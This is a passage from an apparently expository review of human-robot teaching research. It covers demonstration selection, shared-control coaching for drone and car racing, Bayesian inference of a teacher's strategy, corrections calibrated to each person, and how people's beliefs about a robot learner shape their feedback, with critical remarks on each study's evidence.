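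Lee's participants watched robots in simple grid games. They knew what affected the robot's score in each game but not by how much. In one game, a robot delivers a package and loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for going through mud. Each demonstration rules out some reward functions, or possible ways of scoring the game, and Lee rated a demonstration as more informative if fewer remained. The same measure predicts how hard a demonstration would be as a test question, since a person needs a precise idea of the reward function to predict behaviour that only a few would produce. Across the first two studies, with 162 participants in total, people predicted the robot's best path in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

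Using the measure to plan lessons was less successful. In the first study, people who saw the most informative demonstrations did no better on the tests than those who saw the least informative ones, and rated what they had seen as less informative. The second study compared easy-to-hard lessons, hard-to-easy lessons, and lessons with only hard demonstrations. The order made almost no difference. On hard tests, people who had seen only hard demonstrations did better than those who had worked up to them, by 46% to 34%.

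Lee concluded that how much a demonstration teaches depends on what the learner expected to see. Suppose the delivery robot first takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. The learner can tell that the robot prefers to avoid mud, but may think it will always do so. The robot then reaches a wider stretch of mud, which would take four extra steps to avoid, and drives straight through. This surprises the learner and shows that the robot would rather cross mud than take four extra steps. Someone who already expected the robot to drive through would learn much less from the same demonstration.

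Standard inverse reinforcement learning handles these expectations badly because it compares the robot's path with paths that contain one wrong action and are optimal from then on. In one of these, the robot might step aside to avoid the mud and then go through it anyway. No reward function in this game would produce that path, and few people would imagine it. Lee's method instead draws possible reward functions from a model of the learner's belief and works out the path each would lead the learner to expect. It then chooses the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of that belief.

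In a study with 216 participants, this method improved results on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. People also reported more mental effort. The effects on test results came mainly from one of the three games, in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to make later steps easier. To predict the robot's path, people had to weigh the distance to the skateboard against the distance left to ride. Lee suggests that the lessons may have moved past the early ideas too quickly. The robot had planned every demonstration in advance, so it could not detect when a learner fell behind.

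### Testing between lessons

Lee's last method checks the learner's understanding during the teaching. The robot gives a short lesson on one idea, such as how strongly it avoids mud, then asks the learner to predict its path in a new situation. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct path, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake and sets a new test. If the learner gets that wrong too, the robot keeps testing and correcting until they get one right.

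The robot tracks the learner's belief with a particle filter, which Li and colleagues used for a simulated human's estimate of a robot's belief. Each particle is a reward function that the learner might have in mind. Demonstrations and test answers change the particles' weights. If an answer is very unlikely under the current weights, the robot's estimate of the learner's belief was probably wrong, so the robot adds new particles that would explain the answer.

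Lee analysed 204 of the study's 206 participants. One group saw a fixed series of demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third got the full method. All three had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, so the third group did not simply get more teaching. Lee measured regret, meaning how much less the learner's predicted path would earn than the robot's best path. Averaged over two games, regret was 0.42 with fixed demonstrations and 0.24 with the full method, a significant reduction of 43%. The group that got tests and answers without extra demonstrations averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either.

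A further comparison, with 204 participants, asked whether the robot could skip the demonstrations and just tell people its reward function. One group saw the exact points for each feature as numbers and a bar chart, and another saw these as well as getting the full method. The table combines the results of both comparisons:

| What the learner got | Regret, delivery game | Regret, skateboard game | Self-rated understanding of the skateboard game (out of 5) |
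|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| Demonstrations, tests and answers | 0.16 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Full method | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Full method and exact points | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| Exact points only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.3 |

People who saw only the points felt they understood the skateboard game best, yet they were by far the worst at predicting what the robot would do. Knowing how many points each step loses doesn't guarantee that a person can use them to plan a route. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that group went straight to the final tests without practice at predicting the robot's path. Lee also cites a study by Sanneman and Shah in which stating the points worked best, so the best method probably depends on the task.

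Some people could also predict the robot fairly well without being able to describe its reward function. After teaching people with the full method, Lee asked them to guess the points for each feature. Only 59% in the delivery game and 54% in the skateboard game correctly identified which features gained points and which lost them. This again suggests that people do not learn by inverse reinforcement learning alone, although Lee's model of the learner is based on it.

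### Why good help can be bad teaching

Someone learning to race a drone already knows the goal, which is to fly through the gates quickly without crashing. What they lack is the skill. A robot can teach a skill through *shared control*, in which the learner and an expert program steer together:

executed action = α × expert's action + (1 − α) × learner's action

The number α sets how much the robot helps, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control.

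Suppose a learner's steering is 10 degrees off. If α is 0.9, the drone is only 1 degree off and flies through the gate. The learner sees a success and has no reason to change anything. When the help stops, the 10-degree error returns and the drone hits the gate. A robot that maximizes performance during the lesson will choose a high α, because the expert steers better than the learner, and this will hide the mistakes the learner needs to notice. Learners may not object, since the drone is flying well.

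Removing all help at once can also slow learning, so the robot has to decide which mistakes to let the learner make. A beginner who crashes at the first gate every time never gets to practise the second, and may not know which of their many errors caused the crash.

### Handing back one control at a time

Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, use shared control to find out what a learner should practise next, as well as to help them practise it. Their system, Z-COACH, teaches people to drive a simulated racing car. The learner first drives alone and then with α set to 0.8. For each skill, such as steering, the system adds up the following over all the sections of the track:

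(how much the section needs the skill) × (performance with help − performance alone)

The system picks the skill with the highest total, which may not be the learner's weakest. Suppose a driver scores 20 out of 100 for braking without help and 25 with help, and 40 for using the throttle without help and 70 with help. The system would choose the throttle. Braking is weaker, but help barely improves it, so the driver probably isn't ready to learn it.

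The learner then practises for five minutes. The car keeps 80% of the control over everything except the chosen skill, which it leaves entirely to the learner. Someone practising the throttle gets no help with it, but doesn't have to worry much about steering off the track.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the system's choice of skill against the judgment of a professional racing coach, who watched videos of 20 learners and ranked what each should work on. For learners who had driven with strong help, the system's choices matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. They matched much less often when the calculation left out how people drove with help. The test was small, with ten learners in the strong-help group.

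The study had 50 participants, and the researchers randomly assigned the last 30 to practise either alone or with Z-COACH. Everyone then drove without help. Lap times fell by an average of 29 seconds with Z-COACH and 11 seconds with practice alone. Lane-line crossings fell by 33.5 with Z-COACH and 3.4 with practice alone. Both differences were significant, and the coached drivers also drove more smoothly. However, nobody practised a randomly chosen skill with the same kind of help, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right skill and how much came from practising any one skill at a time.

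Participants found this kind of practice more challenging than driving with strong help on every control, but about equally helpful. One participant struggled a lot and did not feel their steering improve during practice, but afterwards was sure it had. A robot that adjusted its teaching to how helpful people said it was might have dropped this approach too early.

### Rewarding the coach for what the learner can do alone

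Z-COACH makes one choice and keeps to it for the whole practice session. The system in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its help from moment to moment. The paper treats coaching as a game in which the coach and learner have different rewards, unlike in an assistance game. The learner's reward depends on how well the task goes with the coach's help. The coach's reward is how well the learner would do from that point on if all help stopped. The coach's best move can therefore be to let the learner fail, even though this lowers the learner's reward at the time.

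The coach trains on simulated learners, who need to behave like people in two ways. They must fly according to their current skill, and that skill must change with practice. Wang and colleagues make them noisily rational, with a β that rises with skill. After each success or failure, the learner's skill may change, with probabilities that follow three assumptions:

- Successes improve skill most often in beginners.
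- Failures improve skill more often in advanced learners, who can get more out of their mistakes.
- Skill can also decline, but this becomes less likely as the learner improves.

The researchers varied the exact probabilities between simulated learners so that the coach would not depend on one particular speed of learning. Calculating how someone would fly without help at every moment takes a lot of computation, so they rewarded the coach for increases in the simulated learner's skill instead. They prove that if a coach makes improvement more likely at every skill level, it also does at least as well on average by the original measure, provided that more skilled learners fly at least as well alone as less skilled ones.

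When the learner is a real person, the coach has to estimate their skill, which it does separately for each gate based on how long they take to reach it. It reduces its help as the estimate rises, and varies the amount of help sharply around the gates, where the learner either passes or crashes. After a failure, it moves the drone back one gate and guides the learner through the section again.

In the study, 33 people each flew two laps alone, up to 15 laps with one of three coaches, and two more alone. One of the other coaches reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The third made the smallest corrections needed to keep the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same kinds of spoken and visual advice.

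| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Smallest corrections | 6.2% | 1.1 |

Only the adaptive coach's learners improved significantly on both measures, but the differences between the coaches were not significant, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.16. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having only 11 people in each group, which is plausible, but they need a larger study to support their claim that their coach outperformed the others. No group practised without a coach, so some of the 27.9% may be what anyone would gain from 15 laps of flying. The final laps came straight after the training, so they don't show how much of the skill would last.

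## Inferring how a particular person teaches and learns

Most of the robots described so far apply one model of teaching or learning to everyone, which is risky because people differ. Losey and O'Malley instead have the robot infer both the target and the person's strategy during the task.

### Updating two beliefs at once

The robot keeps a *joint belief*, b(θ, φ), which gives a probability to every combination of a target θ and a teaching strategy φ. After the person takes action u in situation x, the update is:

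new b(θ, φ) ∝ old b(θ, φ) × π(u | x, θ, φ)

The last term is the probability that someone with that target and strategy would take that action. The robot finds its belief in a target alone by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include that target.

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person points to one short screw and the robot then sorts the others into short and long. The person uses one of two strategies. Some people tend to point to the screw nearest the limit between short and long, giving each screw a weight of exp(−½ × its distance from the limit). Others point to any short screw at random, with a small chance of picking a long one by mistake, so each short screw has a weight of 0.9 and each long one 0.1.

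Suppose there are ten screws, from 1 to 10 cm long, and the longest screw that counts as short is either 4 cm or 8 cm. The robot initially assigns a 25% probability to each of the four combinations. The person points to the 4 cm screw, then to the 2 cm screw in the next round.

| Limit | Strategy | Chance of pointing to 4 cm | Belief after 4 cm | Chance of pointing to 2 cm | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
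| 4 cm | Nearest the limit | 27.3% | 42.1% | 10.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 cm | Any short screw | 21.4% | 33.1% | 21.4% | 51.8% |
| 8 cm | Nearest the limit | 3.9% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 8 cm | Any short screw | 12.2% | 18.8% | 12.2% | 16.7% |

After the first screw, the robot is 75.2% sure that the limit is 4 cm but has learned almost nothing about the person's strategy. Someone who picks the screw nearest the limit would be unlikely to choose the second screw, so the robot becomes 68.5% sure that this person points at random.

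Losey and O'Malley compare this with two simpler robots. One assumes a single strategy for everybody. The other averages over the possible strategies, using starting beliefs about them that it never updates. With the same two screws, their beliefs in the 4 cm limit would be:

| Robot | After the 4 cm screw | After both screws |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes "nearest the limit" | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Assumes "any short screw" | 63.8% | 75.6% |
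| Averages with fixed beliefs | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Updates the joint belief | 75.2% | 82.7% |

The last two robots agree after one screw because neither has yet been able to use what it learned about the teacher. After the second, the joint robot treats both screws as weaker evidence about the limit. This caution would help if the limit were really 8 cm and the person were pointing at random. The two screws would then be unremarkable, but the robot that assumed "nearest the limit" would be 98% sure of the wrong answer.

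The joint robot's estimate of the teacher can also depend on the target. If the limit is 4 cm, it assigns a 63% probability to the person pointing at random. If the limit is 8 cm, the probability is 96%, because both screws are far below 8 cm.

### How well it works with simulated people

Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people who each taught a robot over several rounds. In each round the robot saw one screw and sorted ten. When the two strategies were equally common and the robot knew this, the joint robot made the fewest mistakes. This was nearly guaranteed, because no method can do better on average than Bayes' rule when its list of strategies and its starting beliefs are correct.

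In a harder test, 90% of people pointed to the screw nearest the limit, but the robot started out expecting only half of them to. The robot that averaged with fixed beliefs now did worse than one that assumed everyone pointed to the screw nearest the limit. The joint robot overtook both and ended up sorting as well as a robot that knew each person's strategy from the start.

They then tried a more realistic problem, in which the robot had to infer a reward function on a grid of 64 squares. The simulated person showed which way they would move from every square, with probabilities given by:

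P(u) ∝ exp(α × [Q + φ × (reward of next square − reward of current square)])

Here Q is the value of a move if the person acts optimally afterwards, and α plays the same role as β in the earlier formulas. When φ is 0, the model is ordinary noisy rationality. A person with φ near 1 favours neighbouring squares with high rewards, and a person with φ near −1 favours those with low rewards. The researchers simulated 900 people, with φ spread evenly from −1 to 1. They varied how reliable the people were and how many features the reward function had (4, 8 or 16).

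The joint robot lost significantly less reward in every condition than robots that assumed φ was always −1 or always 1, the two most extreme assumptions available. Losey and O'Malley did not test the standard inverse reinforcement learning assumption, φ = 0, which would have been much closer to the average person. The simulation shows that a robot can infer φ and θ together, but the gain from doing so is probably smaller than these comparisons suggest.

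The robot often could not tell how a person was teaching. When people were very reliable (α = 20), those with different positive values of φ gave such similar demonstrations that the robot confused them. This did little harm to its choices, since it still lost less reward than the robots with fixed assumptions.

In a final test, the simulated people took some random actions, which the robot's model did not include. More random actions made the robot's estimate of φ worse, but it still lost about as little reward as a robot that knew φ. Losey and O'Malley take this as a sign that the method tolerates people who follow none of the strategies on its list. Random actions are an easy case, though, because they don't consistently favour any wrong target. A person with an unlisted habit, such as always pointing to the screw closest to hand, could mislead the robot in the same direction every time.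 With the real teachers in Milli and Dragan's data, the pragmatic robot was no more accurate even when it estimated how pedagogic people were.

### Finding out how a person learns

When the robot is the teacher, it does not know the person's learning strategy, ψ. It still chooses what to show by simulating the person's belief, but it makes a prediction for each possible ψ and averages the predictions, weighting each by its estimate of how likely that strategy is.

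Losey and O'Malley's example is the robot arm that wants to show it is reaching for a plate and not a cup. For each goal it can move directly, exaggerate slightly or exaggerate fully. Some people expect a robot to exaggerate. They think that an arm heading for the plate would choose the three movements towards it with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 45%. Others expect direct movements, and their probabilities are 35%, 20% and 15%. In both cases, the remaining probability belongs to the three movements towards the cup. If it is divided equally among them, and the person starts out undecided, each movement has these effects on their belief in "plate":

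| Movement towards the plate | Person who expects exaggeration | Person who expects directness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 66.7% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| Slightly exaggerated | 85.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Fully exaggerated | 90.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

A robot that assigns equal probability to both kinds of people should exaggerate its movement slightly. This is a good compromise, though not the best movement for either kind.

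The robot can stop compromising once it has compared the person's response with its predictions. If their belief in "plate" rises to about 86%, they probably expect exaggeration, and the robot can exaggerate fully from then on. In simulations with another 100,000 people, after about five steps, a robot that adapted this way was teaching as well as one that knew each person's strategy, even if the adaptive robot's starting beliefs were wrong. A robot that never updated its beliefs about ψ kept compromising.

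These simulated people made the robot's task easy by reporting their exact beliefs after every movement. A real person might instead reach for the plate themselves or look confused. Losey and O'Malley suggest that a robot could test the person, as Lee's robots did, but one right or wrong answer gives the robot much less information than an exact probability.

### Active teaching

If responses are hard to read, the robot may want to choose actions that make differences between people more obvious. Losey and O'Malley call this *active teaching*. The robot picks the action with the highest value of:

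(person's predicted belief in the true target) − λ × (robot's remaining uncertainty about ψ)

*Entropy* measures the robot's uncertainty about the person's strategy. It is zero when the robot is sure of the strategy and highest when all strategies seem equally likely. λ sets how much weight the robot gives to finding out how the person learns. If λ is zero, the robot just teaches as well as it can at each step.

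In the table, full exaggeration teaches slightly less on average than slight exaggeration (75.0% versus 76.2%). But it separates the two kinds of people by 30 percentage points instead of 19, so a rough response is more likely to reveal which kind this person is. A robot with a high enough λ would therefore start with full exaggeration, accepting a slightly worse first lesson to make the later ones better. This would not help if the robot had only one lesson to give.

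A robot could also calculate the best balance by planning several steps ahead with the same kind of hidden-state model used in assistance games, but this is often too slow. Losey and O'Malley proposed active teaching but didn't simulate it. All their results for both directions come from simulated people, so they don't show that real people's strategies are as distinct and stable as the simulated ones.

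### Measuring a teacher's style with tasks that have known answers

Another study, with real teachers, examined the corrections people give while a robot is acting. A robot that only copies demonstrations gets into trouble when it drifts off the path it was shown, because nobody has shown it what to do there. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by letting the robot act while a person indicates, moment by moment, what it should be doing. This works well if the corrections are right, but people often find them hard to give. In a driving task, some people turn the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some turn too late and others too soon.

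Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, developed a system that learns each person's habits and adjusts their corrections accordingly. It works as follows:

1. People watch recordings of a simulated car driving and turn a steering wheel to correct it. A path-planning program has already calculated the right correction at every moment.
2. A neural network learns to predict the difference between each person's corrections and the right ones. It also learns a short list of numbers for each person, called a *personalized embedding*, that describes their style.
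3. A new teacher corrects the same recordings. The network stays fixed, and the system changes only the new teacher's numbers until they fit.
4. The teacher then teaches the car a new task, and the system adjusts every correction before the car learns from it.

The network's input includes what the person did just before and just after each moment, so it can compensate for timing. If someone tends to turn half a second late, and by 30 degrees when 20 would be right, the system can learn to make their corrections smaller and move them earlier.

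*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) tests a system that infers how a person teaches, first on artificial teachers with known habits. The system placed teachers who turned too far at one end of a map and those who turned too little at the other, and separated early teachers from late ones. In a pilot with 34 people, it improved corrections by 63%.

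In the main study, 76 people supplied the data to train the network and 42 others tested it. Each tester taught three simulated cars, in random order, to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. One car used MIND MELD, one used DAgger with unadjusted corrections, and one copied demonstrations. In the calibration tasks, MIND MELD brought the testers' corrections 37.6% closer to the right ones. Its car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the copying car. By the seventh round of teaching, every tester's MIND MELD car had reached the ball at least once. With each of the other two methods, at least one tester's car never reached it during the study.

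MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger increased with a person's tendency to correct late (r = 0.36). People also rated teaching with MIND MELD as less work than with DAgger, although they had to do the same thing in both. Perhaps teaching feels easier when the pupil improves.

This is good evidence that adjusting real people's corrections helps a robot learn. It is weaker evidence for *personal* adjustment, because the study did not test a car that adjusted everyone's corrections in the same way. If most people react a little late, shifting all corrections earlier by the same amount might have achieved part of the improvement. The embeddings did correlate with individual habits, but moderately, at about 0.5 for both timing and turn size. Most of the participants were students, and the new task was similar to the calibration tasks.

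The method also needs a right answer for every calibration task, and it treats any departure from it as a mistake. This makes sense when the goal is to reach a ball. But someone who takes bends wide because they get carsick would also depart from the planned path, and MIND MELD might remove the preference they were trying to teach.

### When two explanations fit equally well

The carsick driver illustrates a general difficulty, which is that a robot sees only what the person does, and a different target can have the same effect on behaviour as a different strategy. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may mind but have been concentrating on the cup.

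Merker and colleagues extend noisy rationality by giving the person a separate β for each feature of the task, which measures how much attention they paid to it. Behaviour then depends only on how much the feature matters multiplied by the attention it got. Suppose two people differ as follows:

- Person A: importance of 4 × attention of 0.25 = 1
- Person B: importance of 1 × attention of 1 = 1

Each possible demonstration has the same probability whichever person gives it. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the robot's beliefs in the two explanations by the same number, so their ratio never changes. If the robot initially assigns B's explanation three times the probability of A's, it will still do so after a thousand demonstrations. Statisticians call this an *identifiability* problem, and more data of the same kind cannot solve it.

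The joint robot avoided this problem with the screws because it considered only two strategies, and they predicted different behaviour. Losey and O'Malley recommend that designers use data from earlier users to build a richer set of strategies that is more likely to include the right one. But each added strategy is also another possible explanation for the same behaviour, so a robot with a very long list may be unable to settle on any target.

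MIND MELD avoids this problem by calibrating on tasks whose target is already known, so it can attribute any difference to the person's style. Merker and colleagues' robot asks the person instead. It first looks for features that vary a lot across the demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady if they are paying attention to it. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the robot compares the variation with simulations in which the feature was or wasn't part of the goal. A language model helps by estimating which features are likely to matter in the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations that take that distance into account. Because the person is now paying attention to the laptop, any remaining variation suggests that they don't mind how close the robot gets to it.

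The researchers tested the method in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. It recovered the reward function significantly better than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature than when they had no guidance or only watched what it had learned. A likely weakness is that a feature may stay steady for reasons other than the teacher's attention. If the laptop was always in the far corner of the table, the robot could mistake this for the teacher's careful attention and never ask about the laptop.

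Comparing several teachers can also help. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate how skilled each demonstrator is without knowing which of their actions were good. They define skill as the share of a person's actions that come from the best policy, and assume all other actions come from one shared, worse policy. Their algorithm starts with random guesses of each demonstrator's skill, uses them to score actions, re-estimates skill from those scores, and repeats.

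Differences between demonstrators make this possible, but the data fit just as well if the algorithm swaps the labels "good" and "bad", so that a demonstrator with a skill of 90% becomes one with 10%. After such a swap, the robot would imitate the demonstrators' mistakes. To prevent this, an expert checks the labels of a few actions. Pan and colleagues used five checks in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

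With six simulated demonstrators whose skills ranged from 10% to 90%, the skill estimates were off by less than half a percentage point. When all six had skills between 5% and 15%, the errors in most tasks were around 10 percentage points, as large as the average skill. Real demonstrators would probably be harder to compare, because they don't all make the same kinds of mistake.

Some methods tested with real people still rely on the designer to judge the teacher's skill. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents a method that tries to learn what teachers meant, not just what they did. The designer sets a number, Δ, low for experts and high for beginners, and the researchers hope the robot will choose it in future. They also warn of a more serious problem when teachers differ in their goals and not just their styles.

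### Teachers who change

All these estimates assume that the person's strategy stays the same for long enough for the estimate to be useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that several earlier methods for learning how a person falls short of optimal behaviour also treat the person's policy as fixed. Schrum and colleagues made the same assumption in the MIND MELD study, but expect people's styles to change over a longer period. Their later system, Reciprocal MIND MELD, is designed to change those styles.

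There is evidence that people can quickly change how they teach. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) guided beginners in demonstrating a movement, using an algorithm that works out which examples would teach the robot best. With eight demonstrations, the guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the movement people had practised and by 70% on movements they had not. Merker and colleagues' question also changes how the person teaches, by drawing their attention to something they had neglected.

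Losey and O'Malley suggest letting the robot gradually forget old evidence, or giving it a model of how strategies change. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that someone points to screws at random, and the person then starts choosing the screw nearest the limit. If each new screw is twice as likely under the new strategy as under the old one, the robot needs to see ten screws before it considers the new strategy more likely. If it assumes a 5% chance that the person switches strategy before each screw, it needs only four. But this robot can never be more than 95% sure of the strategy before it sees the next screw, even if the teacher never switches.

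## What people believe about a robot learner and how it changes their teaching

People often change how they teach in response to what the robot does. They watch it, guess what it has learned, and choose the next lesson to fix whatever still seems wrong. The robot learns from that lesson and behaves differently, and people then interpret the new behavior.

Suppose someone shows a robot where a fork goes by putting one to the left of a plate. The robot then places a fork correctly, so the person moves on to the knife. The robot may have learned "left of the plate" or "20 cm from the edge of the table", and nobody can tell which until someone moves the plate. The person will only think of doing that if they suspect that a robot could learn a rule as odd as the second one. People who misunderstand how a robot learns are therefore less likely to notice when they are wrong about what it has learned.

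### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Much of the research on this cycle goes back to a simple video game in which people teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to play it in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot used *Q-learning*, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how good each action is in each situation.

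Participants used the mouse to send the robot a number between −1 and 1, which the algorithm treated as a reward for what had just happened. They couldn't tell the robot what to do, though they could click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The algorithm ignored these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what people were trying to communicate.

All but one of the participants succeeded, but they didn't teach in the way the algorithm was designed for. The instructions described the messages as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. The robot had not yet done anything useful with it, so they could only have meant that the robot should use it next.

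People also praised the robot more than they criticized it, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, before the robot behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped criticizing it because criticism seemed to have no effect.

The researchers expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the game, but they gave more. Some participants explained that they had realized their feedback was helping, even when the robot didn't react at once. This is the opposite of what Q-learning needs, because early rewards help it more than late ones. Many participants also tried to send the robot messages by clicking on objects, but stopped when this didn't seem to work. The percentages are rough because there were only 18 participants, whom the researchers describe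 as more experienced with machine learning than average. But both the logs and the interviews indicate that people adjusted their teaching to what they believed about the robot.

### When an algorithm treats a message as a reward

Ho and colleagues later found the same tendency to use reward and punishment as messages, which can mislead an algorithm that expects reinforcement. With the settings that Thomaz and colleagues used, Q-learning updates its estimate for an action as follows:

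new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best estimate for the next step − old estimate)

Suppose all the estimates are zero. The robot puts the eggs down, and the person clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "now take the bowl". The estimate for putting down the eggs rises to 0.3 and the estimate for taking the bowl stays at zero, so the robot has learned to put down the eggs.

Praising more than criticizing causes a different problem. Suppose a robot baking a cake has only two steps left, picking up the spoon and stirring, and the person gives +1 for each. If the robot puts the spoon back instead of stirring, the person objects mildly with −0.2. A human pupil would understand the objection at once. But if a reward counts for 0.75 as much with each step of delay, then once the robot is holding the spoon, stirring and finishing is worth 1, while putting the spoon back and repeating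 the cycle forever is worth about 1.26. The robot therefore gets more reward by never finishing the cake. A real teacher would soon stop praising it for picking up the spoon, but until then the praise would train the robot to repeat the cycle.

An algorithm can avoid this by treating feedback as evidence about the target and applying Bayes' rule, as it would to a demonstration. Suppose people praise a correct step 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Praise for stirring then multiplies the odds that stirring is correct by 4.5. Further praise for picking up the spoon raises the estimated probability that this step is correct, but it doesn't lead the robot to repeat the step, because the robot isn't trying to maximize praise.

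The robot still needs the right model of the teacher. Suppose someone praises 90% of correct steps and, to be encouraging, 60% of wrong ones, and criticizes the rest. Their praise multiplies the odds that a step was correct by only 1.5, while their criticism divides those odds by 4. A robot that gave praise and criticism equal weight would learn too much from this person's praise and too little from their criticism.

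### Letting the teacher see uncertainty

Teachers can choose better lessons if they know what the robot is unsure about. MacQuarrie (2012) summarizes a 2008 article in which Thomaz and Breazeal tested several changes to the cake game. In one version, the robot looked at the objects it was considering before it acted, so it looked around longer when it was less certain. People gave it more guidance when it was uncertain and less when it was not.

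The effect was significant but moderate. When the robot looked around, people gave 48% of their guidance at moments when it had at least three equally good options, compared with 36% when it did not look around. Part of the difference may come from timing. The robot looked at each object for a second, so people had more time to step in when it was considering several. When it did not look around, it always paused for the same length of time.

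Two other changes help explain why people praised so much. According to MacQuarrie's summary, praise and criticism evened out when participants could direct a reward at the robot itself. This suggests that some of the earlier praise was encouragement that people had no other way to give. When the robot reversed an action after criticism, people felt less ignored and the robot learned faster. Both original explanations therefore seem partly right.

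### Real and apparent learning

A robot can also give the wrong impression of *when* it learns. Dallas and colleagues propose a scale for how closely a robot's learning is coupled to the person's teaching:

| Coupling | When the robot updates what it has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A warehouse robot moves pallets with a person, but their corrections don't change how it navigates. |
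| Singular | Once, usually after the session | A robot learns from a whole set of demonstrations after the teacher has finished. |
| Iterative | At intervals during the session | A robot pauses to learn after placing each part on an assembly line. |
| Step | Continuously | A robot changes its behaviour while the person is still correcting it. |

Many systems are hybrids. A robot might adjust its grip immediately but wait until the end of the day to update its map.

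The researchers place each system on the scale twice, once for when it learns and once for when the teacher first sees a sign of learning. These times can differ a lot. The cake-baking robot updated its estimates after every action, but many participants thought it learned in stages because its improvements only showed when it started again after a failure.

Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to the 20 studies that met their criteria among the 195 references of one survey article. Three of the studies they classify as having no coupling are the ones mentioned earlier, in which people changed their demonstrations for scripted robots that weren't learning. In one of these, the robot's gaze made it seem to be learning continuously. None of the 20 systems learned purely by continuous updates, so the closest match to human teaching in the sample was this robot, which only appeared to learn.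 People who adapt to such a robot put in extra effort that cannot improve its later behaviour.

A misleading impression can also help. In a study by Hou and others, the robot learned only after it had received all the demonstrations, but in one condition it changed position between them, as if responding to what it had just seen. People in that condition cared more about giving varied examples, and the robot performed better. However, the robot's movement also changed the situation people were demonstrating in, so their beliefs may not fully explain the variety.

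Other studies in the sample suggest that people repeat themselves when they can't see what the robot has learned. In one, some people gave all their demonstrations before the robot began to learn, while others taught a robot that learned during the session and asked for what it needed. The first group took longer, found the work more demanding and gave more redundant examples. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of human input matters more than the amount.

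This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the review cannot establish it. Dallas and colleagues call their work preliminary and say it isn't a comprehensive systematic review. Several of their categories contain only two or three studies, and the studies differ in robot, task and type of feedback as well as in coupling. To isolate the effect of coupling, researchers would need to have people teach the same task to robots that differ only in when they learn.

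### Telling teachers when a lesson has misfired

Richter and colleagues tried to correct people's mental models during teaching by comparing what people meant to teach with what the robot learned. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot a puzzle resembling Sudoku, with tokens that vary in colour, shape and size. Participants showed the robot three tokens per turn, for up to 25 turns. They had to work out for themselves that the robot learned whatever rule the tokens fitted. For example, three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it "unique colours".

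They also typed what they were trying to teach, in at most ten words. The robot never saw this text. A language model matched it to the list of concepts that the robot could learn, and a program called the supervisor calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (number of learned concepts that the person intended) / (number of concepts learned)

The score was 0 if someone taught exactly what they intended and 1 if the robot learned nothing. Someone who wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens would also score 1.

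The formula doesn't account for intended rules that the robot fails to learn. In the earlier example of tokens in three colours but only two shapes, the robot learns one of the two rules the person intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. Richter and colleagues score this case 0.5, which would be correct if they divided by the number of concepts the person intended. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With the formula as printed, the supervisor would tell this person that the lesson had worked.

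One group of 50 received feedback based on the mismatch score. A second group was told only whether the robot had learned something in the last turn, and a third group got no feedback from the supervisor. Everyone could see the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth turn.

| Feedback | Average score (out of 13) | "I have a correct mental model" (out of 5) | "I was frustrated" (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
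| Mismatch with intention | 10.52 | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 | 4.48 |

The mismatch group clearly did better than the group without feedback (p = 0.003). Its lead over the other feedback group, the comparison that tests the idea, only just reached significance in a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for mismatch feedback making things worse, would give p ≈ 0.10.

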